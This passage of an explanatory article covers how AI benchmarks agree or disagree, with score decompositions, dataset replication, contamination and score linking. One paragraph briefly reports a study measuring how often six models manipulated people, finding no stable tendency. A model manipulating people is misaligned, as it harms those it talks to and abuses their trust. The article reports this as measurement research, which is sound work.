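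Some safety benchmarks may mainly measure capability. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The average difference in absolute correlation was 0.04. One of these safety benchmarks, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so more knowledgeable models look less safe on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal was scored as wrong.

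### BBQ and bias

In one item from the social bias test BBQ, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result they found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

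The comparison shows that a rise in BBQ accuracy could come entirely from better reasoning. It doesn't show that BBQ measures no bias, because the bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that one of them could easily correlate more with reasoning than with the other bias benchmarks if ability affects its scores at all.

### Score format or concept?

Desai and colleagues also asked whether benchmarks rank models similarly because they measure the same concept or because they use the same score format. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by format into multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by an AI judge. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format.

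| How formats were grouped | Coefficient for same format | Coefficient for same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| AI judge or not | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Format was a better predictor than concept both times. With only two groups of formats, concept had no detectable positive effect. The result also held when the team replaced its default judge with another model.

In this set of benchmarks, however, format and concept are hard to separate, because the paper lists nine of the ten refusal benchmarks as using an AI judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The tenth refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, is multiple-choice, and it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks. The format may explain this, but so may the task, since picking an option is different from refusing a request. The 0.526 mostly reflects this one benchmark and the agreement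 between reasoning and comprehension scores.

The bias benchmarks provide better evidence that design matters, because several of them test both gender and race. The correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as separate, stable properties of a model, the second correlation should be higher. A general tendency towards bias could explain why gender and race scores agree, but not why different benchmarks of gender bias disagree.

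### Limits of the Desai results

The analysis doesn't remove general ability, which raises the correlations between capability benchmarks. The models range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters among the open ones, so some are much better than others at almost everything. If A and B are two benchmarks and G is general ability, the correlation that remains after removing G is

r(AB without G) = (r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG)) / √((1 − r(AG)²)(1 − r(BG)²))

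Removing the effect of general ability can turn a small difference between correlations into a large one. If every benchmark in Epoch AI's data had a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, the median correlation would fall from 0.79 to 0.42 within categories and from 0.68 to 0.11 between them. In Desai and colleagues' data, the average correlations within and between categories are already equal, so removing general ability would reveal a difference only if some benchmarks depend on it more than others.

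Safety benchmarks can be well made and still agree poorly, because a concept such as bias may have several real dimensions that don't rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs, including pulse and breathing, that needn't correlate. If benchmarks measure different dimensions, averaging them can still be useful, but no single benchmark can replace the others.

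The findings don't depend on old models. Eight of the nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later. The ninth pointed the same way in both halves but was no longer statistically clear with half the models. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38, against 0.21 among the older ones).

### How many separate signals a set of benchmarks holds

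With many benchmarks, a table of correlations becomes hard to read. *BenchScope* condenses it into one number, the effective dimension. It starts from a table with one row per benchmark and one column per model, and subtracts each benchmark's average. It then finds the principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the scores. The first captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of variation that each component captures, then

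effective dimension = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The result is 1 if one component captures all the variance, and 6 if six components capture a sixth each. For two benchmarks with equally spread scores and a correlation of r, the formula reduces to 2 / (1 + r²), so two uncorrelated benchmarks count as 2.

Open LLM Leaderboard v2 ranks open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, the six benchmarks have an effective dimension of 1.66. Six benchmarks with equally spread scores would give this result if every pair had a correlation of about 0.72, which is close to Epoch's median correlation for a different set of benchmarks. The two most similar benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. By the two-benchmark formula, they count as about 1.04 benchmarks, but an equal-weight average gives them a third of the total weight.

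*BenchScope* recommends using the number to find redundancy, not to count abilities. The formula squares each component's share of the variation, so small components barely affect the result. The first component captures 75.6% of the variation, so the result must lie between 1.58 and 1.71 however the other five divide the rest. That remaining quarter could reflect one skill or five, so a result below two doesn't mean that the leaderboard measures fewer than two skills.

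The small components can still change which model ranks first. Removing MMLU-Pro produces a ranking that correlates with the original at τ = 0.946, but the top model drops to fourth and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. That same top model ranks only 441st on MATH.

Effective dimension also depends on which models are included. *BenchScope* sorted the models by average score and recalculated effective dimension for 500 at a time. It was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 for models in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. Someone comparing the best models therefore gets more separate information from the six scores than the overall figure suggests.

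The same method shows how much a benchmark's mix of subjects can affect how it ranks models. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from law to physics, but their effective dimension across 47 models is only 1.1, and the average correlation between two subjects is 0.95. Changing the share of each subject would barely change the ranking of those models, though it could change every model's score if some subjects are harder than others.

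Even when the first component explains most of the variation in scores, benchmarks can rank models with similar scores differently. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, one component explains 95% of the variation, yet even tasks with the same purpose ranked the models very differently. A few very weak or very strong models can account for most of the variation while the order of the others changes between benchmarks.

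### Should a benchmark score points for agreeing?

Qian and colleagues use agreement as a measure of quality. A benchmark's consistency score is its average τ with the other benchmarks in the same domain:

consistency = (sum of τ with each of the other benchmarks) / (number of other benchmarks)

The paper calls a consistency value above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low. Consistency makes up 30% of a benchmark's overall quality score. The rest depends on how well the benchmark separates models and how rarely a small model solves an item that a larger one from the same family fails.

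The consistency score penalises a benchmark for measuring something new, so a good test of an ability that the others ignore would get a low score. A faulty benchmark could also get a low score, and there is no way to separate the two cases from the score alone. A near-copy of an existing benchmark would get a high score. In the mathematics group, for example, OlympiadBench and OmniMath have a τ of 0.99, so each raises the other's consistency, although the second adds almost nothing to the ranking.

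The result also depends on which benchmarks are grouped together. Qian and colleagues put MMLU-Pro in a "knowledge and understanding" group with one other knowledge test, two instruction-following tests and one test of emotional intelligence. Its consistency score was 0.65, the lowest in the group. A knowledge test can rank models differently from a test of emotional intelligence without being flawed.

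The published figures are also inconsistent. Computing τ from the paper's listed scores for its eleven models gives MMLU-Pro an average of 0.85 with the same four peers, higher than the 0.80 for IFEval, one of the instruction tests. The main table gives AIME 2024 a consistency of 0.52, but its four correlations in the appendix average 0.67. Even without these discrepancies, eleven models are too few to rank benchmarks this way. The paper's 95% interval for MMLU-Pro runs from 0.21 to 0.85.

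In practice, the penalty for low consistency is small. AIME 2024 has the lowest consistency of the fifteen benchmarks and still gets the highest overall quality score. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular, and they leave consistency out when they select items for shorter versions of the tests. Low consistency is more useful as a reason to read a benchmark's items and check its scoring than as a measure of its quality.

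### What low and high agreement can mean

Two benchmarks that test the same skill can still rank models differently because of small samples, strict scoring or scores that are too close together. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI judges on several benchmarks. Their agreement scores all fell within 13.5 points on MT-Bench, so small differences in score caused large changes in rank. On JudgeBench, the scores spread over 60.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. However, MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether it recognises correct answers. The drop in rank alone therefore doesn't show whether the close scores or the difference in what is tested matters more.

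Sometimes the supposed trait may not exist in a stable form. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often six models manipulated people in six environments. The average Spearman correlation between environments was 0.055, and the experimenters concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Each environment may instead have measured the tendency too imprecisely. Repeating the test within each environment would help distinguish these explanations, because precise measurements should give similar results when repeated.

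High agreement is just as ambiguous. Two benchmarks may test the same skill, share questions or reward the same answer style, or the models may differ a lot in general ability. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared tests written in several European languages with translations of MMLU. Tau-b ranged from 0.51, for a test of facts about Sweden, to 0.89. The paper warns that even the high values don't show that a translation can replace the local test, because strong models do well on both. It therefore checks whether adding the translated scores improves predictions of local scores based on a model's size and general skill in the language.

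Even a real common factor can have more than one explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component captures about half the variation in scores across its benchmarks. This could be because a single underlying ability helps with every task, or because companies work on many unrelated abilities at once to meet customer demand. A weaker second component favours tasks for agents over vision and mathematics, and Claude models score highest on it. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents. If that explanation is right, two benchmarks that rank models similarly today could rank them differently as soon as a company stops working on one of the abilities.

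A correlation also can't show whether benchmarks differ in composition or in method, because it uses only the total scores. On the imaginary benchmarks A and B from earlier, models X and Y swap places because A has more science questions. The totals could be the same if both benchmarks had the same mix of subjects but B's scoring rule marked some of Y's correct answers wrong because of their wording. The correlation would then be the same too.

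Separating the effects of content and method requires varying them independently. Psychologists have used such designs since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods. A small version for benchmarks would have four tests, with science and humanities questions each asked in multiple-choice and free-text form. If model rankings correlate at 0.8 between the two science tests but at 0.5 between the two multiple-choice tests, subject affects the ranking more than format does. If the figures are reversed, format matters more.

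Existing benchmarks rarely cover every combination in such a design, which is why Desai and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of AI judges from that of refusal. But they have published the answers and scores of all 53 models, so a team could write a free-text reasoning test, run it on ten or more of the same models, and have an AI judge grade the answers. If the resulting ranking were closer to that of refusal benchmarks than to that of other reasoning benchmarks, that would be much stronger evidence that the judge affects the ranking.

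## Calculating how much of a score gap composition explains

A model's accuracy in each category can show whether two benchmarks disagree because of their composition, which a rank correlation can't. In the earlier example, model X's accuracy in each subject was the same on benchmarks A and B, so the whole gap between its scores came from the shares of science and humanities. Now suppose X still gets 60% of A's science items and 80% of A's humanities items right, but gets 50% of B's science items and 84% of B's humanities items right. It scores 66 on A and 75.5 on B. Part of this 9.5-point gap comes from the different shares of each subject, and part from different accuracies on items with the same subject label.

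### Splitting the gap in two

Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates. A town with many old people can have a higher death rate than another town, even if people of the same age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits such a difference into two parts. Keiding and Clayton (2014) give the formula in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* and trace its underlying idea, applying one age structure to every population, back to 1844.

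For benchmarks, let w be a category's share of the items and a the model's accuracy on them. Then the score on B minus the score on A is the sum of

composition effect = sum of (w on B − w on A) × (average of the two accuracies)

within-category effect = sum of (a on B − a on A) × (average of the two shares)

| | Share in A | Share in B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Composition effect | Within-category effect |
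|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 70% | 25% | 60 | 50 | −0.45 × 55 = −24.75 | −10 × 0.475 = −4.75 |
| Humanities | 30% | 75% | 80 | 84 | 0.45 × 82 = 36.90 | 4 × 0.525 = 2.10 |
| Total | | | 66 | 75.5 | 12.15 | −2.65 |

B's larger share of humanities raises X's score by 12.15 points, and the differences within subjects lower it by 2.65. So X scores higher on B even though B's questions are slightly harder for it when both benchmarks are weighted to the average mix of subjects.

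Only the total of the composition column has a clear meaning. The −24.75 doesn't mean that science lowered X's score by 25 points, because a smaller share of science always means a larger share of something else. Points are also a better unit for the effects than percentages of the gap, since composition would "explain" 128% of the gap here.

Both effects have sampling error. If s is the average share of a category, the standard error of the within-category effect is

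SE = √(sum of s² × (SE on A² + SE on B²))

where the two errors inside the brackets are those of the model's accuracy in that category. With 1,000 items in each benchmark, the 95% interval for the −2.65 runs from about −7.0 to 1.7, while the composition effect is accurate to about 2 points. The results would therefore show that B's mix of subjects favours X, but not that B's questions are harder. The second claim would take about 2,700 items in each benchmark.

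### Choosing the target shares

Reweighting is a simpler version of the same calculation. You choose a target share for each category, multiply the model's accuracy in each category by that share, and add up the results. With equal shares of science and humanities, X scores (60 + 80)/2 = 70 on A and (50 + 84)/2 = 67 on B. X's original score was higher on B, so reweighting reverses the order.

Other targets give other answers:

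| Target share of science | X on A | X on B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in A | 66.0 | 60.2 | −5.8 |
| 50% | 70.0 | 67.0 | −3.0 |
| 47.5%, the average of A and B | 70.5 | 67.85 | −2.65 |
| 25%, as in B | 75.0 | 75.5 | 0.5 |

The third row equals the within-category effect. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026), which adapts Kitagawa's method to life expectancy, notes that the two are always equal when the average shares are the target.

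X does worse on B's science questions and better on B's humanities questions, so which benchmark is harder for it depends on how much each subject counts. B is harder when science makes up more than two sevenths of the target (about 29%), and easier when it makes up less. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes the general problem that the results of a two-part split depend on which group's mix is the reference. Kitagawa's averages avoid this choice.

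Some researchers prefer to show the ambiguity as a third part. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a three-part split for its main results and Kitagawa's version as a check. Starting from A, switching only to B's shares would add 9 points to X's score, and switching only to X's accuracies on B would subtract 5.8. The remaining 6.3 points arise because both change at once. X is less accurate on science in B, but science also counts for less there. Kitagawa's formula gives half of the 6.3 points to each effect.

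If you want to know how a model will do on your own work, the shares of that work are the right target. The average shares are a sensible default for explaining the gap between two published scores, but it's worth checking whether the result holds with each benchmark's own shares.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* contains a real case of this ambiguity, although the paper doesn't discuss it. It scored Qwen3-14B on English and Korean test sets drawn with four mixes of subjects.

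| Mix of subjects | English | Korean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of each language's items | 66.2 | 61.7 | 4.5 |
| Stratified, with subjects weighted roughly equally | 60.9 | 60.7 | 0.2 |
| Same as MixEval | 63.5 | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Same as Chatbot Arena | 63.8 | 56.6 | 7.2 |

The gap between the languages ranges from nothing to 7 points. It is only 0.2 points when the subjects count equally, because large differences within subjects nearly cancel out. In science, the model got 79.0% in English and 48.9% in Korean, but in social intelligence it got 53.1% in English and 82.6% in Korean. The Korean questions aren't translations of the English ones, so none of the four gaps measures how well the model understands Korean.

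### Choosing the categories

The choice of categories can matter even more than the target shares. Keiding and Clayton retell a case that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 Danish doctors died. At the national death rate for men of their age, 301 would have died, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard used separate death rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and medicine looked healthy, because many doctors lived in Copenhagen, where death rates were higher.

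The same thing can happen with benchmarks. Suppose the science questions are about biology and physics, and X gets 75% of the biology questions and 45% of the physics questions right on both benchmarks. If half of A's science questions and one sixth of B's are about biology, X's science accuracy is 60% on A and 50% on B, as before. Splitting science into these two subjects leaves every score the same but changes the composition effect from 12.15 to 7.4 points and the within-category effect from −2.65 to 2.1, so B's questions now look slightly easier for X than A's.

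Westergaard advised dividing the data into finer categories until doing so no longer changed the result. Benchmarks usually run out of items before that point. A test of 1,000 items spread evenly over BenchHub's 64 subjects has about 16 per subject, too few to measure accuracy reliably. A more practical check is to repeat the calculation with two or three reasonable lists of categories. If the composition effect stays between 8 and 12 points, we can safely say that composition explains most of a gap of about 12 points. If the effect changes sign, the available labels can't explain the gap.

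Reweighting is impossible for a category that one benchmark lacks. If 10% of A's items are about law and B has none, there is no accuracy for X on B's law questions. Substituting its accuracy on A's law questions would assume that B's were equally hard, which is what the calculation is meant to test. You can leave law out of A and compare the rest, as long as you say that the result applies only to the shared subjects. You can also calculate a range for the within-category effect. The missing accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, and law's average share across the two benchmarks is 5%, so the range is 5 points wide.

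Rare categories cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose 10 of B's 1,000 questions are about law, and you reweight B so that law makes up 20% of the score. Each law question then counts about 25 times as much as any other question. The new score is only about as precise as one from 215 equally weighted questions, by the usual formula for unequal weights.

### Changing the mix of a real test

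*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* ran 15 models on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean items in its main experiments. Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-3.2 are among the 29.5% of model pairs whose order in science is reversed in art and sports. Qwen leads in science by 79.0% to 71.4% but trails in art and sports by 45.8% to 61.1%. On a test with only these two subjects, Qwen would score higher only if more than about two thirds of the questions were about science.

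Most tests have a less extreme mix than that. With the four recipes described earlier, a model's score moved by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest shifts were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. (The scores in the paper's table give a slightly higher English average, 3.7.) BenchHub averaged each score over 100 test sets per recipe and drew all the sets in one language from the same pool of items, so these shifts come almost entirely from composition.

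Much of the shift is common to all the models, so it doesn't affect their order. Changing from a random sample to the stratified one lowered the English scores of 14 of the 15 models, by about 3 points on average. The leader did change in one case. Qwen3-Next-80B leads Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 1 point under three of the English recipes but trails it by 1.7 points with Chatbot Arena's mix. In Korean, it leads under all four recipes.

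The paper also reports that 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones showed a statistically significant change in a model's ranks between two recipes. These percentages are a poor measure of how much composition matters, because they depend on how many test sets the team simulated. Suppose a model's average rank is 5.0 under one recipe and 5.2 under another, and its rank typically varies by about one place from set to set. With 100 sets per recipe, that difference isn't significant. With 10,000, the same fifth of a place would be overwhelmingly significant. The shift in points doesn't grow with the number of sets, so it is the better measure. It is also small enough to miss in practice, because with a single test set of 1,000 items from each recipe, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 4 points.

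The paper then builds test sets for particular uses. For a legal chatbot, it averages a model's accuracy on three groups of questions: those about law, those that need reasoning, and those with free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B comes first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 69.8%, but their order is reversed on the general stratified test.

This shows that the choice of mix can change which model a company would pick, but the new choice isn't clearly better for legal work. Qwen3-Next-80B beats Qwen3-30B-A3B on the law questions, 66.8% to 63.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B ranks first because of the reasoning questions, where it leads 74.4% to 68.2%, and the recipe doesn't require those to be about law. Llama-3-70B has the highest law score, 67.7%, but ranks fifth overall. If law counted twice as much as each of the other groups, the two Qwen models would score about the same. A company that builds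 its own mix should therefore test a few plausible sets of weights before it trusts a one-point lead.

Reweighting a benchmark's items can't show a composition effect if the weights have nothing to do with content. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) applied 100,000 sets of random weights to the items of four benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, a model's score moved by up to 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another, the top two models swapped places under about half of the weightings.

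This is roughly what sampling error would produce, because random weights of this kind make a score vary about as much as a new sample of items would. For a score near 60% on ANLI's 1,200 items, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws should be about 12 points apart. The swaps mean that the top two models are practically tied. Ailem and colleagues also tried weights based on which items models tend to get right or wrong together, and some models moved five places. But one of those schemes keeps only one item from each group, so part of the movement may come from the smaller test.

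### What the rest of the gap can contain

The within-category effect is the part of the score gap that the category labels don't explain. It can come from differences in difficulty, wording, answer keys, the model's earlier exposure to the questions, and how the tests were run.

Labeling errors also end up in the within-category part of the gap. In the simplest version of the example, X gets 60% in science and 80% in humanities on both benchmarks, so its whole 9-point gap comes from composition. If a classifier mislabels 10% of the items in each subject, the measured share of science is 66% in A and 30% in B, a smaller difference than the true one. X also appears to get 60.9% of A's science items right and 65.0% of B's, because a larger share of B's "science" items are really humanities. The formula now attributes 5.3 points to composition and 3.7 to differences within categories, although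 the second figure should be zero.

These errors were random and equally common in both benchmarks, yet they reduced the measured composition effect by about 40%. BenchHub's classifier gets the subject wrong about 13% of the time, so composition effects based on its labels are probably too small. A hand-checked sample can be used to correct the shares, but the mislabelling also distorts the accuracies. To correct those, you would need to estimate the model's accuracy separately for correctly and incorrectly labelled items.

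If you suspect that difficulty is the cause, you can run the calculation again with difficulty bands as the categories. The earlier example of SWE-bench Verified with swapped time bands was a reweighting of this kind. If you suspect wording, the best test is to rewrite a random sample of one benchmark's questions in the style of the other and run the model on both versions.

Statisticians describe the two parts of a gap more generally as the effect of changing the inputs while holding fixed how they relate to outcomes, and the effect of changing that relation while holding the inputs fixed. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives this split for any set of input features.

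In 2023, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky used this idea to diagnose why a model does worse on new data than on the data it was trained on. They compare the two through a third, hypothetical set that contains only inputs common in both. The calculation has three steps:

1. Move from the training data to the shared inputs. A loss of accuracy here means that the new data contain more of the hard cases that the model has already seen.
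2. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the outcomes in the new data. A loss here means that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.
3. Move from the shared inputs to all of the new data. A loss here comes from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

The shared set handles categories that are missing from one dataset, because the second step compares accuracies only on inputs that both datasets have.

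Whether the relation between inputs and scores appears to differ between two benchmarks depends on how fully you describe the inputs. If the only input feature is the category "science", harder science questions in one benchmark look like a change in that relation. If the input is the full text of the question, the same model run in the same way should do equally well on identical questions in both benchmarks, unless the answer keys differ. Most of a within-category effect is therefore a difference in composition that the category labels are too coarse to capture.

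### Collecting the same benchmark twice

Researchers have tested how much can change within categories by building a benchmark a second time. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image-recognition models have to sort into classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, had crowd workers check them with similar instructions, and chose ten for each class.

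Every model did worse on the 10,000 new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best model's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The classes were the same, so composition by class can't explain the drop. Chance can't explain it either, since it accounts for only about 1 point either way at this sample size.

Recht and colleagues divided the possible causes into chance, models becoming fitted to the particular photographs in the old test set over a decade of tuning, and systematic differences between the old and new photographs.

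The pattern across models made the second cause unlikely. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newer models, which had been through more of it, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. A model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 60% lost 13.6 points and a model at 80% lost 11.4. The models' ranking also hardly changed. As the team acknowledged, tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

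The third cause had strong support. For each photograph, the team had recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that the photograph showed the intended object. The team used these frequencies to build three versions of the new test set.

| How the team chose photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
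| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions have the same classes and contain only photographs from the same website that the team had checked by hand. Accuracy still differed by up to 14 points depending on the version, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks in the study.

The first row remained puzzling because that version had been matched to the original on selection frequency, so its photographs should have been equally easy to recognise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because Recht and colleagues had used noisy estimates of each frequency, based on about ten workers. The unfiltered photographs from the website were on average less clear than ImageNet's. If eight of ten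 workers accepted one of them, it was more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same result to be an unclear photograph accepted by chance. Matching on the noisy estimates therefore picked photographs that were harder to recognise than ImageNet's.

In a simple model of this process, the matched set is a mixture of what the researchers wanted and the unfiltered pool. With n workers per photograph,

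share that matches the target = n / (n + c)

where c depends on how much selection frequencies vary. In the team's illustration c is 4, so ten workers would give 71% and forty would give 91%. No finite number of workers gives 100%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for the new one, which was supposed to match it. When they reweighted the new test set to match the original's selection frequencies, as one would reweight a benchmark's subjects, the score gap shrank.

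| Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new ratings | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for noise (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points, give or take 1.5 |

By the last estimate, a composition effect that the first study had tried to remove accounted for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The new ratings came from a slightly different procedure with better-screened workers, but the original data support the same conclusion. When the team repeated the matching with five of the original workers per photograph instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 points to 14.

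The same mistake is easy to make when comparing a new language benchmark with an older, easier one. If you match their items on difficulty, estimated from how many of ten models solve each item, the matched items from the new benchmark will include many that the ten models solved by luck. Other models will do worse on those items, so the new benchmark will seem to be hard for some reason beyond the difficulty of its items. The remedy is to choose the items with one set of results and measure their difficulty again with another.

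### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Contamination raises the model's accuracy on the leaked items without changing their subject or format, so the increase is part of the within-category effect.

The BenchHub team simulated an extreme case with OLMoE, an open model with public training data. It trained one copy on 2,000 problems from MATH's training set and another on 2,000 from its test set. It then ran both copies and three other models on MATH's test set and on a mixed set from nine mathematics benchmarks.

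| Model | MATH | Mixed set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, trained on test problems | 84% | 22% | −62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 35% | +4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28% | 30% | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 26% | +13 |
| OLMoE, trained on other problems | 10% | 16% | +6 |

The contaminated copy came first on MATH and fourth on the mixed set. A mixed test therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the effect of a leak from only one of its sources. The contaminated copy still beat the other copy by 6 points on the mixed set, either because it had learned some mathematics from the test problems or because the set included some of them. Real contamination is usually less blatant than training directly on the test, so its effects should be smaller and harder to see.

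You can look for a leak in the last column by subtracting the other models' average gap from the gap of the model you suspect. This works because a harder test lowers every model's score, while a leak that affects one model changes only that model's gap. Here the other four models gained about 6 points on average, so the contaminated copy did 68 points worse than expected. The method can't detect small leaks, since Llama's and Gemma's gaps differ by 11 points without any known contamination. It also fails if every model has seen the same questions.

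Newly written questions avoid the problem of models having trained on the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. If the new problems had been harder, the leading models should have lost points too, unless they were already close to the maximum score. The uneven losses fit the idea that some models had partly memorised GSM8K or very similar problems.

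## Putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale

Scale AI designed GSM1k to match GSM8K, but no single conversion between scores on the two tests works for every model, because some model families lost points on GSM1k and others didn't. School exam boards that write new questions every year also have to convert scores, so that students don't lose marks for sitting a harder version. This conversion is called equating, and it is the strictest of several ways to link two tests.

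### What two tests have to share

Two benchmarks can be linked only if they have something in common. If the same models run on both, their results show roughly which scores correspond. If different models run on each but the benchmarks share some questions, the results on those questions show how strong one group of models is compared with the other. The tasks on both benchmarks can also be measured against an external standard, such as the time a skilled person needs for each task. Without any of these links, if one model scores 75% on one benchmark and another scores 60% on a different one, we can't tell whether the first model is better or its benchmark is easier.

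Equating also requires both tests to measure the same ability (the "construct") and to be equally reliable, so that luck affects both scores about equally. The conversion must be the same whichever group of test takers it is based on.

The two versions of ImageNet come fairly close to meeting these conditions. They use the same classes and almost the same procedure, and Recht and colleagues' conversion from old accuracy to new held for both older and newer models. GSM8K and GSM1k fail the last condition, and most pairs of benchmarks also fail the first two. For example, no conversion could make scores on GPQA-Diamond, a small set of science questions, interchangeable with scores on MMLU, a large set of questions on dozens of subjects.

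Testing specialists use weaker links in such cases:

| Link | When it applies | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Same construct, equal reliability, same result for every group | Interchangeable scores |
| Calibration | Same construct, but different difficulty or reliability | One scale, with more precise scores on one test than the other |
| Concordance | Similar constructs | Pairs of scores that are equally high within one group of test takers |
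| Prediction | Any correlation between the tests | An estimate of one score from the other |

The choice of link matters most when the data are thin. The five models with scores on both versions of SWE-bench in the same scaffold average 78.3% on Verified and 54.7% on Pro. Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on Verified. Here are four ways to estimate its Pro score from those five models:

| Method | Estimated Pro score |
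|---|---|
| Subtract the average gap in points | 71% |
| Subtract the average gap in log-odds | 86% |
| Match the averages and the spread of the two sets of scores | 92% |
| Fit a regression line | 66% |

Its reported score is 80.0%. The estimates differ so much because the five models all score between 74% and 82% on Verified, so Fable 5 is far outside the range that the link is based on. Their two sets of scores also have a correlation of only about 0.3. (Fable 5's own scores come from developers' documents, so its scaffold may have been different too.)

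### Averages, ranks and win rates

Most leaderboards skip linking and just average the results. The outcome then depends on what they average, as in this imaginary example with four models and three benchmarks:

| | Facts | Maths | Code | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 70 | 61 | 70.3 | 1.67 |
| Model Q | 62 | 72 | 64 | 66.0 | 2.00 |
| Model R | 71 | 60 | 50 | 60.3 | 3.00 |
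| Model S | 69 | 58 | 52 | 59.7 | 3.33 |

P has the highest average score, although Q beats it in both maths and code. P's lead comes from the facts benchmark, where it scores 18 points higher than Q. Without that benchmark, Q leads by 68.0 to 65.5. An average of percentages gives the most influence to the benchmark that spreads the models out most, even if it is the least important one.

Averaging ranks avoids this, but makes the result depend on which other models are in the table. If R and S are removed, Q's average rank becomes 1.33 and P's stays at 1.67, so Q takes the lead without any score changing. R and S, which could easily be two versions of one company's model, score between P and Q on the facts benchmark, so including them puts Q three places behind P there instead of one.

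A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. As with average ranks, the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table. P wins 7 of its 9 comparisons and Q wins 6, but with only P and Q in the table, Q wins 2 of 3. If every model takes every benchmark and there are no ties, win rates always produce the same order as average ranks. You could count only the direct comparisons between P and Q, which Q wins whether or not other models are in the table. But with three or more models, this method can produce a circle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

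Missing results also cause problems for all three methods. If P had not been tested on the code benchmark, its average score would be 75 instead of 70.3. A model can therefore score higher overall when it has not been tested on a hard benchmark, and most models have not been tested on most benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to deal with missing results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

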